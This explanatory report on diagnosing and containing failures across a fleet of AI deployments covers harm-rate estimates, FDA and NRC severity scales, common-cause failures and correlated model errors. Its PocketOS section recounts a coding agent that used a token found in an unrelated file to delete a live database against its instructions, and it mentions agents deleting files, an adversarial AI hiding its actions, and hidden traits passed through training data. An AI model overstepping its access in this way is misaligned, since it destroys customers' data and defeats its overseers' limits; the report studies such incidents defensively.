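Ranking by component would have worked poorly for this mixture of bugs. Two of the bugs, and probably all three, affected Sonnet 4, so it would have looked like the obvious cause, although all three bugs were in the infrastructure around the models. A separate table for each symptom would have worked better. Stray Thai characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service, and a table of those cases alone would have pointed towards its TPU servers. The health-care company should likewise check whether its two agents are failing in the same way.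 If one is paying invoices twice and the other is deleting files, there may be two causes, and the probabilities of 0.20, 0.39 and 0.41 would not apply.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage with a single cause, but its engineers first looked in the wrong place (Cloudflare, 2025). At 11:05 UTC, the company changed the permissions on a database that supplied a file used to distinguish human visitors from automated ones. After the change, the file contained duplicate entries and more than doubled in length. The software that read it crashed because the file, which normally had about 60 entries, now exceeded the limit of 200. Customers' websites began returning errors at 11:28.

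The errors then stopped and started again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare was gradually updating the group of machines that ran the database, which produced a new file every five minutes. Updated machines produced bad files, which made the network fail, and it recovered whenever one of the other machines produced a good file. The engineers thought this looked like an attacker flooding the network in waves, and there had been several large attacks of that kind recently. Then Cloudflare's status page went down as well. The page ran on another company's infrastructure and its failure was unrelated to the fault, but some of the team took it as a sign that someone was attacking both the page and the network.

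Engineers also spent the first hour and a half on Workers KV, a storage service that the fault had slowed down. At 13:05 they let Workers KV and the company's login product bypass the newer version of the crashing software, which reduced the damage before anyone knew the cause. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was responsible. They stopped producing new copies of it at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

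Someone had altered the database 23 minutes before the first errors, so a list of recent changes would have included the cause. But a table that covered only the failing services would have missed it, because the database was not one of them. In an AI fleet, the equivalent would be a shared document store or permissions file that several agents read but nobody thinks of as part of any agent.

The table could have misled the engineers in another way. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, much as the health-care company is replacing its connector, and both versions had read the same bad file. The new version returned errors, while the old one returned none but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks a visitor as an automated program. Websites that blocked such programs therefore turned away real people. Anyone who counted only errors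 would have listed the old version as healthy and blamed the new one.

### The outages of November 2026

A year later, large organisations had a run of failures that looked connected, but no evidence of a link emerged. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed on 12 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the failures that followed. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had an outage. On 17 November Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems.

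Conspiracy theories spread on social media, and Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reported panic buying. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Each organisation gave a different explanation. Apple blamed an internal update, for instance, and the NSA's network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. The director of national intelligence said that its systems had failed to restart after staff patched a recently discovered flaw in PHP, a programming language. Other organisations were also hurrying to install security patches, and this shared pressure may have made failures more likely. But it is a much weaker link than a shared faulty component, and pausing one organisation's systems would not have protected another's.

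Each failure that month needed its own explanation. The group as a whole was not attacked, but a cyberattack did breach an unclassified system at the CIA, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues learned from a person familiar with the breach.

Microsoft's outage is the most useful of these cases for a responder because the rule of looking at recent changes fails there. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the company's final report. The services that failed shared a component, the gateway servers that carried their traffic. But the defect in those servers had arrived with an update in July and lain dormant for more than three months, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor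 cores, where the defect did less harm.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) identifies three ordinary conditions that then coincided: planned maintenance that had reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams to the email gateways, and the busiest hours in North America. The servers could normally have handled all three together, but with the defect they stopped responding, and each one that failed passed its traffic to another with the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% were down. Constantin reports that the company's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that old, so engineers had to write a new update.

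A responder who looked only at that week's changes would have found the maintenance and the traffic shift, and might have looked no further. This gives the health-care company a reason not to set M1's prior too low just because nobody has changed the model for a month. This morning's unusual load could have triggered an old fault in M1.

### Uneven monitoring

All of these methods depend on someone noticing which deployments are failing, and organisations watch some deployments more closely than others. The company's accountants check every payment, and automated tests check the coding agent's work. Hardly anyone checks whether internal search has returned the right document. The two agents known to be misbehaving are also the two that people watch most closely, which may be why their failures were noticed.

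Uneven checking can have a large effect on which deployments appear to be failing. Suppose the payments agent and internal search each produce 200 outputs in a morning and get 5% of them wrong. The accountants check all 200 payments and find about ten errors. If staff look closely at only four of the search results, there is an 81% chance that they will find no errors, in which case search will go into the table as healthy. Components used by closely watched deployments will then be linked to more failures than those used by neglected deployments, even if they are no more likely to be at fault.

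Henry and colleagues worked out how this affects a Bayesian diagnosis. If a fault produces a symptom 90% of the time, recording the symptom as absent makes that fault look nine times less likely than recording it as present. That is reasonable if somebody looked for the symptom and did not find it. If nobody looked, the calculation makes the true cause look less likely only because the evidence was never collected. The bias grows as monitoring decreases. They recommend including the chance of observing a symptom in the calculation, and not counting missing observations as evidence against a cause.

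The table needs a third entry, "not checked", alongside "failing" and "healthy". The duty officer could then ask staff to examine the same number of recent outputs from each deployment, starting with those that use a suspect component. The results could change the ranking. If staff found that the warehouse router had been misdirecting goods since early morning, three deployments would be failing, and all three would use P2. P2's Ochiai score would rise from 0.82 to 1, while the scores for M1 and the new connector would each drop to 0.67. Neither M1 nor the connector could explain the router's failure on its own, so if only one of the three suspects were the cause, it would have to be P2.

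## How much harm each deployment could do if left running

Which deployment to pause first depends on how much harm each could do, as well as on which component is probably at fault. Internal search and the note summariser could have the same defect, but an hour of wrong search results would mostly waste staff time, while an hour of wrong summaries could injure a patient. The duty officer therefore needs a harm rate for each deployment that assumes it has the fault, and a separate estimate of the chance that it does. Lowering a deployment's harm rate because it looks healthy would count its apparent health twice.

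### Five factors

An estimate can start from a simple multiplication:

harm rate = errors per hour × people or systems each error reaches × harm to each × share of the harm that nobody can undo

The harm rate should count only the extra errors that the fault causes. Suppose the payments agent makes two more wrong payments an hour than usual. Each goes to one supplier, the average amount is $40,000, and the company expects to get half the money back. The harm rate is 2 × 1 × $40,000 × 0.5, or $40,000 an hour.

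The fifth factor is how long an error goes unnoticed, which affects harm through the other factors. A bank may be able to cancel a wrong payment that an accountant spots within the hour, but a month later the money may be gone. If a summary omits a patient's allergy, one doctor might read it on the first day and four by the end of the week, and any of them could prescribe the wrong drug. A deployment that nobody checks can therefore have a high harm rate even if it makes few errors.

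An hourly error count works badly for agents that act in bursts. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at about 466 a second. Nobody could have measured that rate in time to act on it. For an agent like this, the officer should estimate the chance per hour of a destructive episode and multiply it by the harm one would do.

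### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) covers the recovery.

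| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April, afternoon | The agent runs into a problem with its credentials. It finds an access token in an unrelated file and uses it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The deletion takes nine seconds. |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane publicly alerts Railway's chief executive. |
| 25 April, morning | People arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them. |
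| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data. PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup. |
| 27 April | Railway recovers the data, apparently in full. |

The agent's task had low criticality. If the agent had done it badly or not at all, PocketOS would have lost a little test work. But its blast radius included every customer's live records, because the token it used could delete them. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also do this. A company that ranked its agents only by the importance of their jobs would have put the PocketOS agent near the bottom. The health-care company's note summariser is the opposite case, with high criticality and a small blast radius.

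Nobody could have paused the agent in nine seconds, but backups limited the damage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, says the company keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure, even if they haven't asked for backups. While PocketOS waited, it rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too.

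The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered a way to limit what a token could do. Crane says it did not. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one made it easy to end up with too much access.

The case also shows that responders can be unsure during an incident whether the harm is reversible. On the Saturday, a responder would reasonably have assumed that three months of data were gone for good. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Railway later confirmed to Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). A Swedish television production seems to have been less fortunate. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an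 agent deleted the final cut of a reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the deletion erased months of work weeks before release.

### Permissions and connections

An agent that can only read data can still leak it or mislead the people who rely on its answers. If it can also write data, it can corrupt or delete records that other systems use. If it can spend, money may leave the company before anyone checks, and if it can send messages, its mistakes reach outsiders. An agent that controls machinery can also cause physical damage. The warehouse router, for example, can send refrigerated medicine to a loading bay where it will spoil.

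These categories overlap. An agent with no authority to make payments can still run up a large bill by repeating an expensive operation, which *SoK* calls "Denial of Cash" when an attacker causes it. The same review lists over-broad tokens as a condition that lets attackers move from one system to another. A malfunctioning agent can use such a token to do the same without an attacker, as the one at PocketOS did.

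The officer should therefore list what each agent's credentials allow, including any credentials left in files it can read. An agent's instructions are a poor guide to what it could do. PocketOS's agent had been told never to run destructive commands unless a user asked, and it later acknowledged breaking that rule. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's priorities, though this ranking reflects their judgement rather than a count of losses.

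A deployment can also do more harm if it is connected to other agents. If customer chat looked up its answers through internal search, a fault in search would also reach customers, and the harm rate for search would have to include chat's resulting wrong answers. A coding agent that can change the payments agent's software can cause wrong payments even if it has no permission to spend money. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the term "cascade event" for a failure that spreads through loosely connected AI systems faster than people can oversee it, and compares it to a flash crash in a financial market. The estimates for the example fleet assume that its six deployments have no such connections.

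### Dividing a service into cells

A company can limit how much of a service one failure affects by dividing the service into cells in advance. Each cell is a complete, independent copy of the service that handles a fixed share of the work, such as the customers of one region. A simple router sends each request to the right cell. *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact*, customer guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of a service with ten cells that receives 100 requests. If one cell fails, 90% of the requests are unaffected.

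Suppose the health-care company had divided customer chat into ten equal cells and a bad update reached only one of them. If the harm rate for the whole service were $10,000 an hour, the rate for that cell would be $1,000. The officer could also pause that cell and leave the other nine running. Engineers could find the cause more easily, too. They would have fewer machines to examine, as AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* points out, and they could compare the failing cell with nine others that do the same job.

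But cells don't limit the harm from a fault that reaches all of them. AWS warns against sharing data or components between cells and against updating every cell at once. Cells have to share a router, so AWS recommends keeping it simple. If all ten chat cells had received the new tool connector on the same day, a faulty connector would affect every customer, as it would without cells. So would a fault in a base model that every cell calls. Cells would help the company this morning only if it had introduced the connector in one cell first.

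Separation can also fail when one credential works in both environments. PocketOS kept its test and live environments apart, much as a cell design would, but the same token worked in both.

### Harm rates for the six deployments

The duty officer can estimate a harm rate for each deployment in the example. Suppose the summariser handles 20 requests an hour, the router 60, customer chat 200 and internal search 50, and the fault would spoil 1% of them. For the two failing agents, the officer can use the errors staff have already seen. All the costs are invented.

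| Deployment | Calculation for one hour | Harm rate ($ thousand an hour) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note summariser | 0.2 wrong summaries × 1 in 20 chance of serious injury × $5 million | 50 | 10–100 |
| Payments agent | 2 wrong payments × $40,000 × half not recovered | 40 | 20–60 |
| Coding agent | 1% chance of destroying a major database × $2.5 million, plus 5 ordinary defects × $1,000 | 30 | 7.5–130 |
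| Warehouse router | 0.6 misdirected consignments × $20,000 | 12 | 6–24 |
| Customer chat | 2 wrong answers × 1 in 100 chance of injury × $500,000 | 10 | 1–50 |
| Internal search | 0.5 wrong results × $2,000 | 1 | 0.25–3 |

The payments figure is the most reliable because the company knows how much it pays and can count the disputes. Its range comes from assuming that between a quarter and three quarters of the money is lost. The router's figure is also fairly reliable, since warehouses keep records of spoiled and late stock.

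The summariser's figure depends on how often a wrong summary leads to a serious injury. Doctors will catch some errors because they know the patient or check the full record. If one wrong summary in 100 causes a serious injury, the harm rate is $10,000 an hour, and if one in ten does, it is $100,000. The company is unlikely to have good data on this. The injury rate is even harder to estimate for customer chat, because most wrong answers do no harm and the company may never learn about the few that do. The range for customer chat assumes that between one in 1,000 and one in 20 wrong answers causes an injury.

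Five sixths of the coding agent's figure comes from the possibility that it destroys a database, which probably won't happen. If the hourly chance of this is 0.1%, the harm rate is $7,500, and if it is 5%, the harm rate is $130,000. The officer can reduce this uncertainty within minutes by checking what the agent's credentials allow. If they don't let it delete a database, only the $5,000 of ordinary defects remains. If they do, the next question is whether the agent can also reach the backups.

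The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top three is doubtful, but search belongs near the bottom under almost any assumptions. The rates also change over the day. If the clinics close at six, the summariser does little harm overnight, while a payments agent that works through the night keeps losing money with nobody checking it.

### Two severity scales

Regulators have long had to judge hazards without putting a price on them. When a company recalls a food, drug or medical device in the United States, a committee of scientists from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates the health hazard under a regulation known as 21 CFR 7.41. FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* reproduces its six factors:

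- whether the product has already caused disease or injury
- whether existing conditions could contribute to the hazard
- the hazard to different groups of people, especially those at greatest risk
- how serious the hazard is
- how likely it is to occur
- its immediate and long-term consequences

FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) lists questions for these factors that largely overlap with the harm rate. The committee asks how often people use the product, how many injuries have occurred relative to that use, and whether monitoring patients could reveal the defect before it hurts them. It also asks whether infants, elderly people or surgical patients are exposed, which an average would hide. A summariser used in intensive care should have a higher harm rate than one used for travel vaccinations, even if both make the same number of errors.

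After the evaluation, the FDA assigns the recall to one of three classes defined in section 7.3 of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Class | Definition | Closest matches in the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious health consequences or death | Perhaps the note summariser |
| II | Temporary or reversible health consequences are possible, or serious ones are a remote possibility | Customer chat, warehouse router |
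| III | Health consequences are unlikely | Payments agent, coding agent, internal search |

The summariser is hard to classify. When the FDA itself orders a medical device recall, it takes "reasonable probability" to mean more likely than not. In the example, a wrong summary has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a serious injury, which is well below that threshold but not remote. The class also depends on the period considered. At 0.2 wrong summaries an hour, the chance of at least one serious injury reaches 50% after about 69 hours. A cautious officer would choose Class I, since nobody knows how long the diagnosis will take.

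The classes work reasonably well for deployments that can hurt people but are of little use for the rest. Class III contains both the payments agent, which could lose $40,000 an hour, and a search tool that could lose $1,000. It would also contain an agent like the one at PocketOS.

Gruetzemacher's three classes are designed for much larger AI emergencies, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly. An incident is Class 0 if it does not justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, Class 1 if it does, and Class 2 if it justifies a widespread emergency shutdown of that infrastructure. Class 0 measures can go as far as disrupting a whole data centre, so all six deployments would be in Class 0 at most. The company's incident may not qualify at all, because its staff can still switch the agents off. The classes also depend on how drastic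 a response the incident merits, so responders cannot start with them when choosing a response.

Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents is more useful at this scale. In an accidental incident, disconnecting the systems from each other ends the problem, and automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly are suitable. In an adversarial one, the AI works against the people trying to contain it, so they should keep each restriction until they have verified that the threat is gone. If the coding agent began copying itself or hiding its actions, its past error rate would no longer be a good guide to its harm rate.

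### Ranking injuries without pricing them

Many people will object to valuing a serious injury at $5 million, or at any other sum. A company can avoid setting such a value by sorting its deployments into tiers according to the worst injury each could credibly cause, and using dollar estimates only to rank deployments within the same tier. The FDA's manual has five levels that would work as tiers: life-threatening, severe (permanent and significant disability), moderate (significant but temporary disability, or minor but permanent), limited (minor and temporary) and none.

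The company needs a rule for which harms count as credible. Otherwise every deployment could reach the top tier, since an out-of-date document from internal search might conceivably lead to a death. The company could count an injury only if the faulty deployment would cause at least one like it in 1,000 hours. Suppose under this rule the worst injuries from the summariser are life-threatening, those from customer chat are moderate and those from the router's late deliveries are limited. The other three deployments cause none that count, provided the coding agent cannot access patients' records.

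| Deployment | Tier | Rank by tier | Rank by harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note summariser | Life-threatening | 1 | 1 |
| Customer chat | Moderate | 2 | 5 |
| Warehouse router | Limited | 3 | 4 |
| Payments agent | None | 4 | 2 |
| Coding agent | None | 5 | 3 |
| Internal search | None | 6 | 6 |

Tiers are quick to apply, and they spare the duty officer an argument about the value of a life during an incident. But they still involve a trade-off between injuries and money. On the example's figures, chat would cause one moderate injury every 50 hours, while the payments agent would lose $2 million in the same time. Anyone who ranks chat higher implicitly values one such injury at more than $2 million. Some people would accept that valuation, but the tiers leave it unstated, and they would also rank chat above an agent losing $10 million an hour.

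The company may not need to settle the dispute over what dollar value to put on a serious injury, because it can check whether the value would change the order. With the other figures unchanged, the summariser has the highest harm rate at any value above $4 million. People who disagree about whether the right value is $5 million or $50 million, or who refuse to name one, can still agree that the summariser comes first.

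## How likely the healthy deployments are to fail too

The harm rates for the six deployments assume that the deployment has the fault. For the four that look healthy, the duty officer also needs to know how likely each one is to have it. On an ordinary day, that probability might be about 1% for each. Now that the payments agent and the coding agent have failed, the probability is much higher for any deployment that uses a suspect component.

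### Probabilities for the four healthy deployments

The router, the summariser and customer chat each use exactly one of the three suspects. If a faulty component causes the fault in every deployment that uses it, each of these three deployments is as likely to have the fault as its suspect is to be the cause.

| Healthy deployment | Suspect component it uses | Probability that it has the fault |
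|---|---|---|
| Warehouse router | Platform P2 | 0.41 |
| Clinical note summariser | Model M1 | 0.39 |
| Customer chat | New connector | 0.20 |
| Internal search | None | 0.02 |

The first three figures are linked. If exactly one suspect is at fault, exactly one of these three deployments has the fault, so finding it in the router would rule it out in the other two. A fault that needs two suspects together would affect none of the three. Giving such combinations the earlier prior of 0.10 would lower the router's figure to 0.30, the summariser's to 0.29 and chat's to 0.14.

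The 0.02 for internal search is a rough allowance for a cause that is not on the list. The officer might reach it by assuming a one-in-ten chance that the cause is unlisted and a one-in-five chance that such a cause also affects search. The same allowance would change the other three figures only to 0.39, 0.37 and 0.20, so the example keeps the original ones.

### Delayed onset

A deployment that uses a faulty component can look healthy for two reasons. The fault may not affect it. If M1 had become worse at using tools, for instance, the agents would perform worse but the summaries might not. Or the deployment may be vulnerable but not yet have received the kind of request that triggers the fault.

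The trigger can be as small as a line in the instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used extra training to give language models an unwanted liking for a particular animal. The liking usually appeared only when a model's instructions matched those used in the training. With matching instructions, one model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers to questions about animals, but with different ones it did so in only 1%. Two deployments of M1 with different instructions could differ as sharply, and a small edit to the healthy one's instructions could bring out the fault.

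Suppose the officer thinks there is an even chance that a fault in M1 would not affect the summaries at all. The summariser's lack of trouble is then weaker evidence against M1, and the probability that M1 is the cause rises slightly, from 0.39 to 0.42. But the probability that the summariser itself has the fault falls to 0.19. Without some reason to believe that summaries are immune, 0.39 is the more cautious figure for the summariser.

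The figures also change as time passes without new reports. Suppose that another hour passes without one, that the request volumes and 1% error rate are those used for the harm rates, and that someone would have noticed any spoiled request.

| Deployment | Now | After another quiet hour |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse router | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Clinical note summariser | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Customer chat | 0.20 | 0.05 |

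The summariser becomes more suspect even though nothing has gone wrong with it, because the calculation assumes that one of the three has the fault and the summariser has had the fewest chances to show it. Part of the rise depends on that assumption. With the 0.10 prior for combinations, the summariser's figure would rise only from 0.29 to 0.34, because a quiet hour also makes it more likely that none of the three has the fault.

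Without waiting for real requests, the company could run 300 old clinical notes through an isolated copy of the summariser and have people check every summary. If they found no extra errors, the summariser's probability would fall from 0.39 to 0.03. At five minutes a summary, the checking would take 25 hours of staff time. A smaller test could be more informative if the officer chose notes similar to what the failing agents were handling when they malfunctioned.

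Nuclear plants carry out similar checks. If a pump fails because of a design deficiency, for example, staff might test the flow of the other pumps of that type, according to plant documents published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But the NRC does not lower the estimated risk when equipment passes such a test. According to its *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for NRC analysts, shared failures are so rare that the remaining equipment would normally pass anyway. Lowering the estimate would hide a small chance of a serious accident.

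The NRC's rule suits its purpose of judging, after an event, how dangerous the underlying lapse was. A responder deciding what to pause should use test results, but give little weight to a test that the deployment would probably have passed even with the fault.

### A dependency that customers had not listed

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 shows why even internal search needs an allowance for the chance that it will fail too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services rely on DynamoDB. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into network addresses. Three copies of an updating program kept DynamoDB's DNS entry current.

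Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one copy, which was running unusually slowly, replaced the current list of addresses with a much older one. Another copy was clearing out old lists at the time and deleted this one, even though it was now in use. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, so programs could no longer find the database. AWS had run three copies so that the system would survive the loss of one, but the defect was in how the copies interacted.

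Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but related problems lasted until the following afternoon. Users lost access to ChatGPT and Perplexity, and the outage also affected Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). A company that kept one of these assistants as a fallback for another could have lost both, even though different companies make them.

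For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used one type of login could not run queries on Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, because Redshift relied on a login service in Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to. Customers whose logins were stored in Redshift itself were unaffected. A hospital group with all its data and computers in Europe would have had no reason to list Virginia as a dependency.

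Some of the damage was delayed. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but AWS had trouble starting new ones. When the credentials of some Redshift machines expired, the system tried and failed to replace the machines. AWS did not finish restoring them until early on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB. Anyone who had paused a healthy deployment that morning by shutting down its server might have been unable to restart it.

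The list of components should therefore include what each deployment needs to log in, renew its credentials and restart, as well as what it uses while running. Suppliers may have to provide some of this information, but they may not know all of it. AWS, for example, describes Redshift's reliance on Virginia as a defect.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes they cannot name. The nuclear industry led this work, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guidance to a 1975 reactor safety study. The concern is that redundant parts may not fail independently. A second pump is a poor safeguard if the same dirt blocks both.

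The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the rest happen independently. If each of two units fails with probability q, then:

probability that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both units fail, and the second is the probability that both fail from separate causes. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, which gives a total of 0.00108. If the units were independent, the probability would be 0.0001, so a 10% share of common causes makes losing both units almost 11 times as likely.

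By the time a responder steps in, one unit has already failed. The chance that the second has failed too is the chance of both failing (0.00108) divided by the chance of one failing (0.01), or about 11%. A fallback that seemed to have a 1% chance of failing is therefore much less dependable once the deployment it replaces has failed.

The NRC's handbook makes a similar calculation, with a more detailed model, for three emergency diesel generators, any one of which is enough. Before any failure, the chance of losing all three with a shared cause involved is 0.000105. Once one has failed, it is 0.0039, or 37 times higher. The chance of losing all three would rise even if the generators failed independently, because only two more would have to fail, but it would rise to only about 0.0007.

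β is hard to estimate, and engineers have tended to set it too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For valves, detectors and similar safety equipment, they recommended values of 11% to 20%. An industry handbook had used 5% to 7% for the same equipment. The installations also differed widely, and some had no shared failures at all for certain equipment.

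These values are unsuitable for language models, which fail for different reasons than valves do. The beta-factor model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. This assumption matters less for a group of two, such as a deployment and its fallback. The NRC uses the more detailed method in its own work but accepts that the beta-factor model can be useful when data are scarce.

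### Choosing a fallback for the payments agent

When the company knows which components are suspect, it can make a better estimate than a general β gives. Suppose it wants another AI system to take over from the payments agent, which uses all three suspect components. The chance that the replacement has the fault depends on which of those components it also uses.

| Fallback | Suspects it still uses | Probability that it has the fault |
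|---|---|---|
| M2 on P2 with the new connector | P2, new connector | 0.61 |
| M1 on P1 with the old connector | M1 | 0.39 |
| M2 on P1 with the new connector | New connector | 0.20 |
| M2 on P1 with the old connector | None | 0.02 |

If the company changes only the model, there is still a 61% chance that the replacement has the same fault. A backup model helps little in this incident unless the company can also run it on the other platform with the old connector.

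β becomes useful again for hidden links between components that look separate. Suppose the fallback were a smaller model from M1's supplier, on P1 with the old connector. The supplier may have trained both models on much of the same data and may run them with the same software. If the officer guesses that one M1 fault in five would also affect the smaller model, its probability is 0.39 × 0.2, or about 0.08. The allowance for unlisted causes brings that to 0.10. The one in five is a guess, so the officer should also try one in two, which gives 0.22.

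### Models that make the same mistakes

M2 comes from a different family, but it may still repeat some of M1's ordinary errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. They used two public sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 questions and the other from 71 models on 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

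For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This avoids treating two good models as dependent just because both are usually right. In the set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger set they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

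In the larger set, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and having the same underlying architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these links. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

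The questions may explain part of this agreement. If one wrong option is tempting, people answering independently would also tend to choose it, so a comparison with random choice would overstate how much the models have in common. The figures also cover only cases where both models are wrong, but a responder needs to know how often that happens.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, come closer to that. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and ran the programs on the same tests. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

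They then combined five programs at a time by majority vote. Reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so a copy of M1 with reworded instructions is unlikely to be a useful fallback for M1. The problems came from programming contests and excluded the easiest and hardest, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyday work.

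Other studies from 2026 also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that grade other models' answers. Two graders trained from one base model with different random starting points had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was lower, at 0.24, but still well above the zero expected if their errors were independent.

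These studies concern mistakes that models make in normal operation, which the company's usual error rates already include. They do not show that M2 will suddenly break down because M1 has. The studies matter more when the company uses M2 to check M1's work, since both may make the same mistake in a summary.

### Traits passed on through training data

Models can also resemble each other because one was trained on the other's output. Tang, Anand and Paulo build on an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. A "teacher" model that favored a particular animal produced sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those sequences sometimes came to favor the same animal, even though the filtered data never mentioned it. The original experiments suggested that the preference transferred only if the two models started from the same initial weights, the values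 that training adjusts.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that traits passed between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but usually much more weakly than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were copies of the same small Pythia model, 97% of trained students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. Between models with different architectures, the share was 14% and the median increase was 2.5 points.

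*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the effect is weaker in other models because the hidden signal partly depends on features peculiar to the model that produced it. Some models may be immune. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma but found essentially none in Ministral.

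Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues concluded that it was a fragile by-product of a common shortcut, training only a small add-on to the model, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues later produced it without the shortcut, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Their work mostly concerns animal preferences, and some of their strongest results for transfer between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. These results are far from showing that a payments agent could inherit a tendency to pay invoices twice.

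The company should still ask whether M2's supplier trained it on M1's output. If so, M2 could have inherited a bad habit from M1 even if the supplier removed visibly bad examples from the training data. A habit inherited months ago would not by itself explain why two agents began to misbehave this morning, but it could if a supplier had just updated a model or a new kind of request had triggered the habit.

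### When diversity protects

Diversity helps most when deployments differ in the component at fault. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon, for instance, avoided the stray Thai characters of August 2025. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. Neither group needed a different model, because both faults were in the hosting.

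Physical and organisational separation can also reduce shared failures. In the NRC's preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at US reactors between 1989 and 2021, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. NRC analysts now multiply the usual parameters by 0.1 for failures across units. But different designs can still fail together if they share a small part. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both failed because of the packing that seals the pump. A shared tool connector could similarly cause two otherwise different AI systems to fail.

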